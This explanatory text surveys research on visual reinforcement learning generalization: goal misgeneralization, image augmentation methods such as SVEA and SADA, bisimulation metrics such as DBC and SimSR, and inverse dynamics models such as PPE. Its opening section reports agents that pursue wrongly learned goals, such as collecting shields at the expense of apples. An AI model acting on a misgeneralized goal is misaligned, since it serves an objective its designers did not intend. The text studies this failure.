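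The definition has gaps. Koch and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low reward". Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it would succeed after a little extra training.

Some cases are hard to place:

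- **CoinRun** is the standard example of a wrong goal, but "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" could also be a set of reflexes. The random script, which has no goal at all, got almost as many coins. The cheese maze is stronger evidence, since finding the same corner in maze after maze takes more than a fixed direction of movement.
- **Pong** fits both descriptions. The agent may have the goal of matching the opponent's paddle, or it may have the right goal and use the paddle to work out where the ball is. If it stays level with a frozen opponent, it is still competent at matching, but this would be true under either description. The remedy is also the same, because training against a frozen opponent breaks the link in both cases.
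- **Planning agents** can have both failures at once. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose targets and then judge whether they can reach them. This judgement is part of their competence, but it also filters out bad targets, so improving it reduces both kinds of failure.

The clearest evidence that a wrongly learned goal differs from a failure of perception comes from a grid world in which Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from the monsters. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. When tested in episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It recognised everything on the screen correctly, and shields had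 been useful earlier in the same episode, so masking or filtering the image would not have helped. Training on episodes of 100 steps did help, because the agent then experienced periods without monsters.

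## Varying the images during training

The simplest way to help an encoder handle unfamiliar images is to train it on more varied ones. Data augmentation creates that variety without new levels by altering images from the agent's stored experience while keeping the actions and rewards that went with them.

### Small shifts and crops

In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), Laskin, Lee and colleagues compared ten ways of altering images, including crops, rotations, black patches and random recolouring. To crop, they rendered each frame at 100 × 100 pixels and cut out a random 84 × 84 piece. They cropped all the frames in a stack at the same position, because different positions would have made the agent's body seem to jump and hidden its real speed.

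The two most helpful augmentations were cropping the image and placing it at random inside a larger frame. After 500,000 steps on the walking task, plain SAC scored 42 and SAC with augmentation scored 918, close to the 948 of an agent that received the physical quantities directly.

DrQ, from *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), shifts the image by up to four pixels in each direction and can average the critic's estimates and training targets over several shifted copies. Its successor DrQ-v2, from *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), pads each side of the image by four pixels, repeating the boundary pixels, and then randomly crops it back to its original size.

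These methods mostly make learning faster and more stable. The camera in the Control Suite keeps a fixed position relative to the agent, so learning to tolerate shifts should help little there. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022), researchers trained DrQ-v2 on the cheetah-running task and switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps. Performance, if anything, improved slightly, while an agent trained without shifts did not make consistent progress. The shifts seem to matter mainly early in training, when learning is unstable.

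Strong augmentation is meant to help agents handle distractors they did not see in training. Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated photograph. Random convolution passes the frame through a convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but roughly preserves shapes.

### Why strong augmentation breaks Q-learning

Algorithms such as DQN and SAC learn their value estimates partly from their own earlier estimates. Suppose the agent saw image o, took action a, got reward r and then saw image o′. The critic's training target is

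y = r + γ · Q̄(o′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, a′ is the action the agent would take next, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. Training moves the estimate Q(o, a) toward y.

The naive approach randomly alters both o and o′. Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and Q̄ gives 80 for the clean next image but 60 and 100 for two overlaid versions of it. The target is then 80.2, 60.4 or 100, depending on the image, so the critic is trained toward different values for the same transition. In SAC, the actor also chooses a′ from the altered image, which adds more error. These errors enter Q̄ and then the later targets, so they can compound until learning diverges.

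In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang identify a further problem, which they call over-regularization. If the critic cannot fit the altered images well, their large errors dominate the gradient and spoil its estimates for clean images too. Their method, SVEA, makes three changes:

1. It computes y from the clean next image only.
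2. It trains the critic on a clean and an altered copy of the current image, with the same target and equal weight: L = ½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(o_aug, a) − y)².
3. It trains the actor on clean images only. The actor shares the critic's encoder, so it should benefit from whatever the encoder learns to ignore.

("Clean" images here still get the small random shifts.)

Hansen, Su and Wang tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a mark or push a cube to it. The table shows success rates in the training scene and in 25 new scenes with different camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

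| Method | Reach, training | Reach, new scenes | Push, training | Push, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100% | 60% | 76% | 26% |
| DrQ with random convolution | 59% | 77% | 13% | 12% |
| SVEA with random convolution | 100% | 89% | 72% | 48% |

Naive augmentation made the agent worse at the reaching task in training but better at it in new scenes. With the same augmentation, the agent hardly learned the harder pushing task. SVEA learned both tasks about as well as DrQ, but its success at pushing still fell by a third in the new scenes.

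### Rotated and shifted images

SVEA's actor never trains on altered images, so it depends on the encoder giving the same output for the clean and altered versions. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) points out that a convolutional encoder can learn this for colours but not for rotations or large shifts. Rotating the image changes the encoder's output, so the actor receives a representation unlike any it saw in training. Even with colours, the critic may learn some of the tolerance in its own layers after the encoder, which the actor doesn't use.

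Their method, SADA, keeps SVEA's rules for the critic but also trains the actor on altered images. The critic judges the actor's choice from the clean image, so the altered half of the actor's loss is

L = −Q(o, π(o_aug))

The actor has to find a good action from the altered picture, while the judgement of that action stays reliable. Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents with rotations, shifts, convolutions and overlays, and measured the average return over six tasks:

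| Method | Test images rotated or shifted | Test images with new colours or videos |
|---|---|---|
| SADA | 690 | 658 |
| SADA, with only the actor's input altered | 655 | 432 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| DrQ, with strong augmentation everywhere | 217 | 246 |
| DrQ, without strong augmentation | 184 | 322 |

Augmenting the actor's input accounts for nearly all of the gain on rotated and shifted images, while augmenting the critic's input matters more for colours and videos. But the agents trained on the same kinds of rotations and shifts that appear in the test, so the 690 is weak evidence of how well they would handle other changes of viewpoint.

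The gain also varied by task. SADA and SVEA scored almost the same at walking in front of the hardest videos (270 and 264), and DrQ without strong augmentation outscored SADA at running under mild colour changes (341 to 252).

### Consistency losses

A consistency loss directly penalises the network for giving different outputs for two views of the same state. Methods differ in which outputs they compare. SODA, for example, compares representations.

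Dupuis and colleagues argue that matching representations is more than the task requires. Two images with the same representation always get the same value, but two images can get the same value without having the same representation. Their method, VIBR, therefore applies the constraint to the value estimates. Let Q_k be the estimate from view k of the current state, and y_l the target from view l of the next state. The loss is

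L = mean of (Q_k − y_l)² + β · variance of (Q_k − y_l)²

over all pairs of views, which makes four pairs when there are two views. The variance term penalises a critic that is accurate on clean images but poor on distracted ones. Unlike SVEA, VIBR uses distracted images for some of its targets, though it averages over all the pairs instead of drawing one target at random.

Dupuis and colleagues compared VIBR with several methods that trained on the same pairs of views. On the test's four levels with distractors, VIBR's interquartile mean score was 65% higher than the next best method's, and its relative generalization gap was 54% smaller. All the methods scored about the same on clean images, so VIBR's advantage doesn't come from learning the basic task better. A simple baseline that matched the encoder's outputs failed completely.

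VIBR trains on several views of the same moment, which requires a simulator or several cameras. Training with stronger distractors improved its score on the hardest test level but lowered it on all the others, including clean images.

**World models** need consistency in their predictions too. TD-MPC2 plans by running its learned model several steps ahead, so an encoder error in the first step carries into every later prediction. In VIGOR, Park and colleagues give half of each training batch small shifts and the other half shifts plus an overlay. From either starting image, the model has to predict the representation of the next frame as it looks with small shifts only:

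L = ‖d(z_t, a_t) − z_weak,t+1‖²

Here z_t is the representation of the starting image, d is the learned dynamics model, and the same loss applies at each step of the planning horizon. Another loss pulls together the representations of the weakly and strongly altered versions of a frame.

Averaged over their seven distractors, the returns were:

| Method | Control Suite | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|
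| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| SRM, which masks random frequencies in the image | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR's lead over SRM is small on the Control Suite. On the manipulation tasks, the lead is 44% when measured by the mean but 16% by the interquartile mean, so a minority of successful runs probably accounts for much of the difference. In tests on two tasks from each benchmark, VIGOR without the prediction loss kept 89% of its Control Suite score but only 46% of its manipulation score. Adding VIGOR to DreamerV3, a different world model, raised DreamerV3's mean Control Suite score from 635 to 768.

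**Splitting the representation** is the approach of Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*. Their method, T2RD, divides the representation into a content part and a style part, and only the content part reaches the policy. Three losses shape the split:

- The clean and altered versions of an image must have the same content.
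- The altered image's content and the clean image's style must together reconstruct the clean image's full representation. Any leftover style from the altered image would make the reconstruction worse.
- The altered image's content and the action must predict the content of the next clean image. This encourages the content part to keep what matters for control.

The table shows returns when a video replaces everything behind the body, including the floor. PIE-G uses an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

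| Task | DrQ | SVEA | PIE-G | T2RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 121 | 385 | 600 | 444 |
| Stand | 252 | 834 | 852 | 895 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 100 | 403 | 786 | 616 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 38 | 335 | 762 | 833 |
| Swing up a pole | 136 | 393 | 401 | 725 |

T2RD's lead over SVEA comes partly from its augmentation, which chooses between overlay and convolution at random. When Wang and colleagues used the same mixture in SVEA, its score rose from 335 to 650 on the finger task and from 393 to 592 on the pole task, closing about 60% of the gap on each.

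### What pretrained encoders add

An encoder pretrained on photographs has been trained on far more varied images than one simulated task can provide. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this helps mainly under drastic changes. Averaged over the five tasks in the table, PIE-G, which uses such an encoder, scores 680 under these changes and SVEA scores 470. The two are nearly level when only the colours change (896 and 889), and SVEA is slightly ahead when a video replaces only the sky (848 to 835). The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because the two methods may differ in other ways.

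The agent also doesn't learn from pretraining which features matter for its task. Wang and colleagues note that general-purpose features still mix an object's position with its colour, texture and lighting. A policy trained on one red cube can therefore depend on the cube being red, even if the encoder represents cubes of every colour well.

### What augmentation cannot do

Varying the images requires knowing which visual differences are irrelevant to the task. In image classification, a cat is still a cat after heavy distortion, but Dupuis and colleagues point out that in control, a small visual difference can call for a very different action. The same concern applies to CLOP, Bertoin and Rachelson's method, which swaps neighbouring features inside the network instead of altering pixels. CLOP assumes that a good action stays good when objects move slightly, which is reasonable in many platform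 games but doubtful for putting a peg into a hole.

**Changing colours can remove information the task depends on.** The robot arm from earlier must fetch a red block and leave a blue one alone. If it earns a reward of 1 for reaching for the red block, and random convolution then turns that block blue and the other one red, the critic learns that reaching for a blue block is worth 1. If recolouring randomly swaps the two colours in half of the training images, the critic's best estimate is 0.5 for either block, and the agent can only guess which to fetch.

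Colour doesn't always matter this much. The goal in Hansen, Su and Wang's reaching task was a red mark, yet SVEA with random convolution succeeded every time in the training scene. The scene had only one mark, so the agent could probably recognise it in any colour that stood out from the table.

Training on one kind of image variation may not help with another. When Wang and colleagues tested T2RD on the finger task, convolution scored higher than overlay on new colours (973 against 882), but overlay scored higher on the hard videos (464 against 227). A mixture of the two beat both, scoring 984 on new colours and 833 on the hard videos. Park and colleagues found that VIGOR stayed robust when they replaced overlay with convolution or SRM, so its consistency losses may reduce the dependence on any one augmentation. But that test covered only three tasks, and VIGOR still performed poorly with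 unseen camera rotations.

### A rule for choosing augmentations

The rule is to use an alteration τ only if it leaves the value of every action unchanged:

Q(τ(o), a) = Q(o, a) for every image o and action a

In practice, nobody knows Q exactly, but a person can usually judge whether the same action is still right for the altered image. *rQdia* (2025) gives the example of an agent that earns reward for moving right. If the image is rotated but the stored action and reward stay the same, the reward may no longer match the image.

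For the red block, the rule excludes random convolution, hue changes and conversion to grayscale. It allows small shifts if all frames in a stack move together, and new backgrounds if the simulator can draw them without changing the blocks. Overlay on the whole frame is a borderline case because it also tints the blocks, so someone should check a sample of the altered images to make sure red and blue are still easy to tell apart.

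Among the alterations that pass, the best ones resemble the changes the agent will face, and a mixture is usually safer than a single kind. If the agent's score on unaltered images during training falls well below that of an agent trained without strong augmentation, either the alterations are hiding something the task needs or the learning has become unstable. Computing the targets from clean images, as SVEA does, helps show which, because it removes one major cause of instability but can't restore missing information.

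## Making states that behave alike look alike to the agent

Image augmentation requires a person to decide which visual differences don't matter. Bisimulation methods try to learn this from the rewards and from what happens next. If two images lead to the same rewards whatever the agent does, the encoder should represent them the same way, however different they look.

### The bisimulation relation

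Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Because the definition is recursive, the rewards must also match after any later sequence of actions. It compares groups of next states because two walkers in front of different background videos never reach the same image, though they can reach images in the same group.

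Ducks on a pond change neither the rewards nor the path, so states that differ only in their ducks are bisimilar. States with different reaching targets or traffic lights are not bisimilar, because the reward depends on those features.

Two states that differ only in a brake light showing the driver's last action are bisimilar, because the light affects neither the reward nor anything that happens later. A representation based on bisimulation therefore discards the light, although the exogenous block model has to keep it.

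An environment can have many bisimulation relations. As Freed and colleagues note, even the relation that treats every state as different satisfies the definition. The useful one is the coarsest, which merges as many states as the conditions allow without lowering the optimal return.

### Turning the relation into a distance

The relation is brittle, because a reward of 1 in one state and 0.999 in another is enough to separate them. The bisimulation metric measures how different two states are instead:

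d(x, y) = |r_x − r_y| + γ · W(next states of x, next states of y)

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. The probabilities of x's next states can be pictured as one pile of earth and those of y's next states as another. Turning the first pile into the second means moving earth from states x′ to states y′, and W is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times d(x′, y′).

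Since d appears on both sides of the formula, the calculation starts with every distance at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

Suppose a walker has the same pose in front of a beach and in front of a street, and in either place it falls on the next step with probability 0.5. The rewards are equal, so the first term of the distance is 0. The closest matching of the two next-state distributions pairs falling at the beach with falling in the street, and staying up with staying up. The states in each pair differ only in background and start at distance 0, so the distance between the two original states stays 0 in every round.

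For two states that each lead back to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the successive rounds give 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542, and the distance settles where

d = 0.2 + 0.9d, so d = 2

The two states have values of 10 and 8, so here the distance equals the difference in value. The distance is never smaller than that difference, but it can be larger. A state that gives a reward of 10 once and then nothing has the same value as one that gives a reward of 1 forever, yet the distance between them is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18.

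If every reward the agent has seen is zero, both terms are always zero and all distances collapse to 0.

The formula doesn't specify which action the agent takes. The original metric uses whichever action makes the two states differ most. A later version, the on-policy metric, uses the average reward and the next states under the current policy, so it ignores differences that appear only after terrible actions.

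Neither version is practical to compute exactly from images. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) estimates that each round of computing the original metric takes, in practice, roughly as many operations as the number of states to the fifth power times the number of actions. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about 10¹⁶ operations, and an agent that learns from images would meet far more than 1,000 states.

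### Deep Bisimulation for Control, term by term

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) avoids computing the full table of distances. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train the encoder so that the distance between two representations approximates the on-policy metric. For two stored observations i and j, the loss is

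J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(z̄_i, a_i), P̂(z̄_j, a_j)) )²

- ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the distance between the two representations, summed over their components. This is the part that training adjusts.
- |r_i − r_j| is the gap between the two stored rewards.
- P̂ is a learned dynamics model that predicts the next representation as a Gaussian, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each component. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians, √(‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + ‖σ_i − σ_j‖²).
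- The bars on z̄ mean that the gradient doesn't flow through those copies, so the last two terms act as a fixed target, much like the target in Q-learning.

For example, suppose two representations are 1.5 apart, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, the predicted next representations are 1.2 apart and γ is 0.99. The target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.688, so training pushes the representations slightly further apart. If the rewards and predictions were identical, the target would be 0 and training would pull the representations together, however different the images looked.

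DBC gets its pairs by shuffling each training batch and matching it with the original. It updates the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn. The policy is trained with SAC, whose critic also trains the encoder. Unlike Dreamer, DBC never reconstructs the image.

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on control tasks with clean backgrounds, moving coloured circles or natural videos. On clean backgrounds, a method that reconstructs images generally did best. With videos, DBC did substantially better than the alternatives. An agent trained with only the circles also coped with videos.

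In a simulated highway drive with realistic scenery, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the reward and its own next representation. But the comparison used only three seeds, and DeepMDP's crashes were milder than DBC's.

An encoder trained on walking also worked, without further training, for new policies that stood or ran. Zhang and colleagues explain that the rewards for these tasks depend on the same features of the body. They expect the same encoder to fail at picking up objects, because it would have learned to ignore the objects. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) likewise argues that, for pretraining, bisimulation suits a known reward better than a task that may change.

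### What MICo, SimSR and RAP change

MICo avoids the computation needed for the Wasserstein distance by sampling one next state for each observation and using the distance between the two samples, rather than finding the best way to match the possible next states. The update target is |r_x − r_y| + γ · U(x′, y′), where U is the current distance estimate. The update needs no dynamics model, and Castro and colleagues prove that it converges to the exact MICo distance when U is stored in a table and the step sizes are suitable.

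However, MICo can give a state a positive distance to itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of the two looping states from the earlier example, which are 2 apart. Two independent draws of the next state differ half the time, so the expected distance between them is 1, and with γ = 0.9 the state's distance to itself is 0.9. The walker that might fall has the same problem, since MICo sometimes compares falling at the beach with staying up in the street.

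MICo represents the distance between two states as the sum of two terms, one for the lengths of their vectors and one for the angle between them. The length term allows a state to have a nonzero distance from itself. Adding the MICo loss improved all five value-based agents that Castro and colleagues tested on 60 Atari games, and it also improved SAC on 12 control tasks. The loss can therefore help learning in general, but the experiments did not test whether it removes distractors from the representation.

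Luo and colleagues describe two successors to MICo. One of them, SimSR, gives all representations unit length and measures the distance between two representations as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It also samples next representations from a learned model rather than from stored data.

RAP corrects an error in the reward term. The on-policy metric needs the gap between average rewards, but DBC, MICo and SimSR use the gap between two sampled rewards. If a policy chooses at random between actions that pay 0 and 1, comparing a state with itself gives a sampled gap of 0.5 on average, although the true gap is 0. RAP estimates the variance of the rewards and subtracts it:

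reward gap = √( average of (r₁ − r₂)² − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂) )

In the example, this is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0. RAP's definition also compares average next states, so randomness in the environment's response to an action no longer adds to the distance.

### Comparing actions instead of rewards

Policy similarity embeddings, a 2021 method by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, replace the difference in reward between two states with the difference between their best actions. Two game screens are close if the best move is the same in both and remains the same afterwards. The method then trains the representation with a contrastive loss, which pulls similar pairs together and pushes others apart, using the computed similarity instead of a yes-or-no label.

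The identical openings of the two Ninja levels differ in value by about 1.8, so a reward-based metric that bounds differences in value must place them at least that far apart, even though the right move is the same in both. A distance based on actions separates them only to the extent that their later moves differ, so it trains the encoder less strongly to recognise the level. Computing this distance requires good policies for the training levels, so it is less useful when finding a good policy is the hard part.

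### Exploding and collapsing representations

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that DBC departs from the theory by using W₂ instead of the original Wasserstein distance, using different distances between representations and inside W₂, and relying on a learned dynamics model. As a result, the proof that exactly one correct metric exists no longer applies.

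As a result, learned distances can explode. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true distance can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But a learned model can predict next states further apart than any real ones. If its predictions are always 5% further apart than the current representations and the rewards are equal, each target is about 1.04 times the current distance. After 100 rounds, the distance has grown about 48-fold.

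Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong keep representations from exploding by shrinking any whose length exceeds half the largest possible distance, which would be 50 here. In a version of the pole-balancing task with rare rewards, DBC's representations exploded and it failed, while DBC with this limit reached the maximum return.

The opposite failure is for the representations of different states to collapse together. When transitions are deterministic, the average distance between states equals the average reward gap divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, if half the states the agent visits give a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the average distance is 50. If only one state in 1,000 gives a reward, it is about 0.2, and if none does, it is 0. The agent then can't tell states apart well enough to find the reward, and without the reward its representations stay collapsed. The original metric over all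 actions would not collapse this way as long as some action somewhere gives a different reward, but an agent can't compute that metric from rewards it has never seen.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two remedies. One gives the agent a bonus for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly. The other trains the representation to predict which action led from one state to the next, which preserves information about what the agent controls even when there is no reward.

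They tested these remedies on pole balancing, with the rewarded range of angles cut to 1% of its usual size. SAC solved the task without distractors but failed when they added many random numbers to the observation, while their method still succeeded. In a car task with very rare rewards, no method worked without the exploration bonus, and DBC with the bonus was unstable until they also limited the length of its representations.

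On two image-based control tasks, the method clearly beat DBC. It was competitive with SAC when there were no distractors, and learned slightly faster than SAC with video backgrounds.

### A moving target that can preserve a shortcut

The on-policy metric changes whenever the policy does. Zhang and colleagues prove that DBC's distance converges if the policy improves continuously, but the policy acts on the encoder's output, so a bad encoder can stop the improvement that the proof assumes.

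Luo and colleagues show that even an optimal policy may not give the right distances. Suppose an agent can take a near coin, which pays 0.9 immediately and ends the game, or a far coin, which pays 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9. A policy that takes the near coin when the background is a forest and the far coin when it is a beach is therefore optimal, although it reacts to the background. The two starting states differ only in background, but their on-policy distance is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the loss trains the encoder to keep them apart.

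They also prove that the on-policy distance between two images with the same task state is 0 if the policy already ignores the noise. This condition limits how well the distance can correct an agent that already relies on the background, because the learned distances may preserve that reliance.

### Fixed datasets

Bisimulation methods often did worse than other ways of learning representations from fixed logs of recorded behaviour, even though the metric should be easier to learn when the policy that produced the data no longer changes. *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zang, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces much of this to transitions missing from the data.

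Suppose a log contains two transitions with zero reward and no record of what happens after either next state. The encoder could place the two starting states 9 apart and the two next states 10 apart. With γ = 0.9, the loss is (9 − 0 − 0.9 × 10)² = 0. But if the environment never gives a reward, both distances should be 0. An agent that could still act in the environment would eventually visit the next states and correct the error.

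Zang and colleagues' main remedy is an expectile loss, which penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. As this imbalance grows, the learned distance approaches the largest distance the logged actions support. This limits the influence of pairs the log doesn't cover.

Rescaling rewards helps SimSR learn from logged data. Its cosine distance can't exceed 2, but the targets can reach 100 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.99, so no encoder can match them all. Multiplying the reward gap by 1 − γ brings the largest target down to 1. Without this step, SimSR failed on almost every tested dataset of logged physical quantities.

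On eight image datasets from two control tasks, the changes raised SimSR's total score from 3,507 to 4,043 and MICo's from 2,715 to 3,253. The best alternative method scored 3,571. But half of MICo's gain came from a single dataset. SimSR also scored 580 on recordings of expert walking, compared with 850 for an encoder trained to predict actions. Each result is an average over three seeds.

Researchers are still revising the metric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual reward gap can't represent some situations and that the balance between rewards and next states should adapt during training. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an on-policy bisimulation loss to a world model that the agent uses for planning.

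### A test of whether the distance loss helps

Most of the methods combine the distance loss with other losses, so a good return doesn't show that the distance loss was responsible. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with plain SAC and DeepMDP in a single codebase. The five were DBC, MICo, SimSR, RAP and DBC-normed, which is DBC with Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's length limit but not their other two remedies.

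The 370 task configurations covered 20 control tasks with physical quantities as input and 14 with images:

| Input and distractor | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Physical quantities with added random numbers | 200 |
| Physical quantities mixed with random numbers by a random matrix | 30 |
| Images, same kind of background in training and test | 84 |
| Images, unseen backgrounds in the test | 56 |

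They used 12 seeds for the tasks with physical quantities and 5 for those with images.

They also measured the encoder directly. For each observation, they created others with the same task state but different noise and calculated the average distance between the representations (Pos). They then calculated the average distance between representations of observations drawn at random (Neg). The denoising factor is

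DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If pairs of observations with the same task state are on average 1 apart and random pairs are 4 apart, the factor is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. If both averages are 4, the factor is 0 and the encoder has filtered out nothing. The factor is 1 for a perfect encoder.

The denoising factor is easy to compute in a simulator that can draw the same pose in front of several backgrounds. But an encoder that kept only a walker's height would also score 1, so the factor must be reported alongside the return. The factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparing two agents that collected different data isn't rigorous.

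Luo and colleagues therefore added an isolated test. A SAC agent collects the data, and a separate encoder learns from it using only the loss under test. The encoder does not influence the agent, so every loss is tested on data from the same kind of agent.

### What the study found

DBC, the method usually chosen to represent metric learning in comparisons, did worst overall. Plain SAC and DeepMDP were strong baselines. SimSR was best on most tasks with physical quantities and RAP was best on most image tasks, but the distance loss seems to explain little of either result.

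SimSR also includes a self-prediction loss, which trains it to predict the next representation from the current representation and the action. When Luo and colleagues removed this loss, SimSR's performance fell sharply. RAP's published settings give the angle between representations a weight of one in a million, which, as Luo and colleagues note, almost disables metric learning, so the metric probably doesn't explain RAP's good performance on images.

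Layer normalization, which rescales each representation to a standard mean and spread, made a large difference. The table shows the average return on six tasks whose observations included 32 strongly varying random numbers:

| Method | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
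| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

SimSR gained nothing from adding layer normalization because it already normalizes its representations. With layer normalization, DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR without any distance loss. On images, where the encoders already had layer normalization, removing it hurt every method substantially.

In the isolated test on the same six tasks, encoders trained only on a distance loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped little, and adding a distance loss generally didn't help. Layer normalization greatly improved the denoising factor of the self-prediction encoders but only modestly improved that of the distance-loss encoders.

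Grayscale video, the standard test in metric learning, was barely harder than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP, so success on it is weak evidence that a method removes distractors. Fresh random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition, although an earlier study of Atari games found natural video harder than noise. On unseen backgrounds, all methods struggled after training with a single still image, and performance fell more with coloured video than with grayscale.

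The study kept most of the original hyperparameters, which researchers had tuned for images, even when the inputs were physical quantities. It also simplified some methods to isolate the distance loss. For example, it ran MICo with smaller networks and a different reward scale than the published code uses, so the full version might do better. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the distance loss than against each complete method, and they cover only continuous control with SAC.

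### Why the guarantee does not carry over

Luo and colleagues apply the argument from the walker example to every action to prove that the exact metric over all actions removes all exogenous noise.

The five metric methods replace that metric with either its on-policy version, which removes the noise only if the policy ignores it, or the MICo distance, which can be positive even between a state and itself. They compute reward differences from stored data collected by older policies. Most also depend on a learned dynamics model, and other losses train the same encoder.

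The dynamics model can even reintroduce distractors that are correlated over time, such as moving ducks. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* reports that DBC does not guarantee the coarsest relation, and that it captures such noise as a by-product of learning to predict the next representation.

DeepMDP also aims for bisimulation. A representation that exactly predicts the reward and the next representation meets both conditions in the definition of bisimulation, so DeepMDP approximates the relation without estimating distances. This probably explains why adding a distance loss to self-prediction helped so little. The small gain doesn't make bisimulation the wrong goal.

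But an encoder that kept every duck could also satisfy both conditions, so something other than exact prediction has to limit what the representation can hold. VIBES, the world model from Freed and colleagues, targets the relation directly and limits the representation by making it narrow and noisy.

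## Filtering out what the agent cannot control

Bisimulation methods have nothing to learn from until the agent finds a reward. Another family of methods learns from the agent's actions instead, by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two observations. This network is called an inverse dynamics model, or inverse model. Ducks swim the same way whether the agent walks left or right, so their positions don't help with the prediction, and an encoder with limited capacity can drop them. The agent's own position does help, so the encoder has to keep it.

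The simplest version uses consecutive frames:

L = −log P(a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1}))

The loss is 0 when the model gives the true action a probability of 1. Training needs no reward and, unlike Dreamer's training, does not involve reconstructing the image.

### Why two consecutive frames are not enough

Suppose an agent starts in a lobby, where "left" leads to a west room and "right" to an east room. In either room, "up" leads to a balcony and "down" to a cellar. Suppose also that the encoder gives the two balconies the same representation and does the same for the two cellars. If the agent goes from the west room to a balcony, the action must have been "up", and the same is true from the east room. The loss is 0, but if the reward is on the west balcony, the representation lacks information the agent needs to find it.

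A longer gap exposes the error. If the model is given the lobby and then the west balcony two steps later, the first action must have been "left". With the balconies merged, its best prediction gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. Training on this gap therefore pushes the model to represent the two balconies differently.

Efroni and colleagues prove that a one-step inverse model can merge any two states that share no possible previous state, even in a deterministic environment. In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues report the same failure on a real robot arm with nine positions. Their one-step model merged the centre-left, centre and centre-right positions, as the theory predicted. An autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, instead merged positions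 that looked alike.

### PPE, step by step

Efroni and colleagues propose Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), an algorithm that predicts the whole sequence of actions, or path, since the start of the episode. It works only if the controllable state starts out the same or almost the same in every episode and responds almost deterministically to actions. The noise can start anywhere and change at random.

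PPE works through the time steps of an episode in order. At each one, it does the following:

1. Take the paths kept from the previous time step, one for each controllable state the agent can reach by then.
2. Extend every path with every possible action.
3. Pick one of the longer paths at random for each episode, run it, and store the final image with the path that led there.
4. Train a classifier to predict the path from the final image.
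5. Compare the paths in pairs. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability across the images, they lead to the same state, so delete one of them.

For example, suppose paths 1 and 2 end in a kitchen and path 3 ends in a garden. A perfect classifier gives the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for a picture of the kitchen, and 0, 0 and 1 for a picture of the garden. Paths 1 and 2 always get the same probability, so PPE deletes path 2. The probabilities of paths 1 and 3 differ by 1/2 on the kitchen pictures, which are two-thirds of the data, and by 1 on the garden pictures. The average gap is 2/3, well above PPE's threshold of 5/8 divided by the number of paths (about 0.21), so PPE keeps both.

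The kitchen pictures may also contain a television, but the classifier has no use for it. The probability of an image x after a given path splits into three factors:

P(x | path) = q(x | s, ξ) · P(s | path) · P(ξ)

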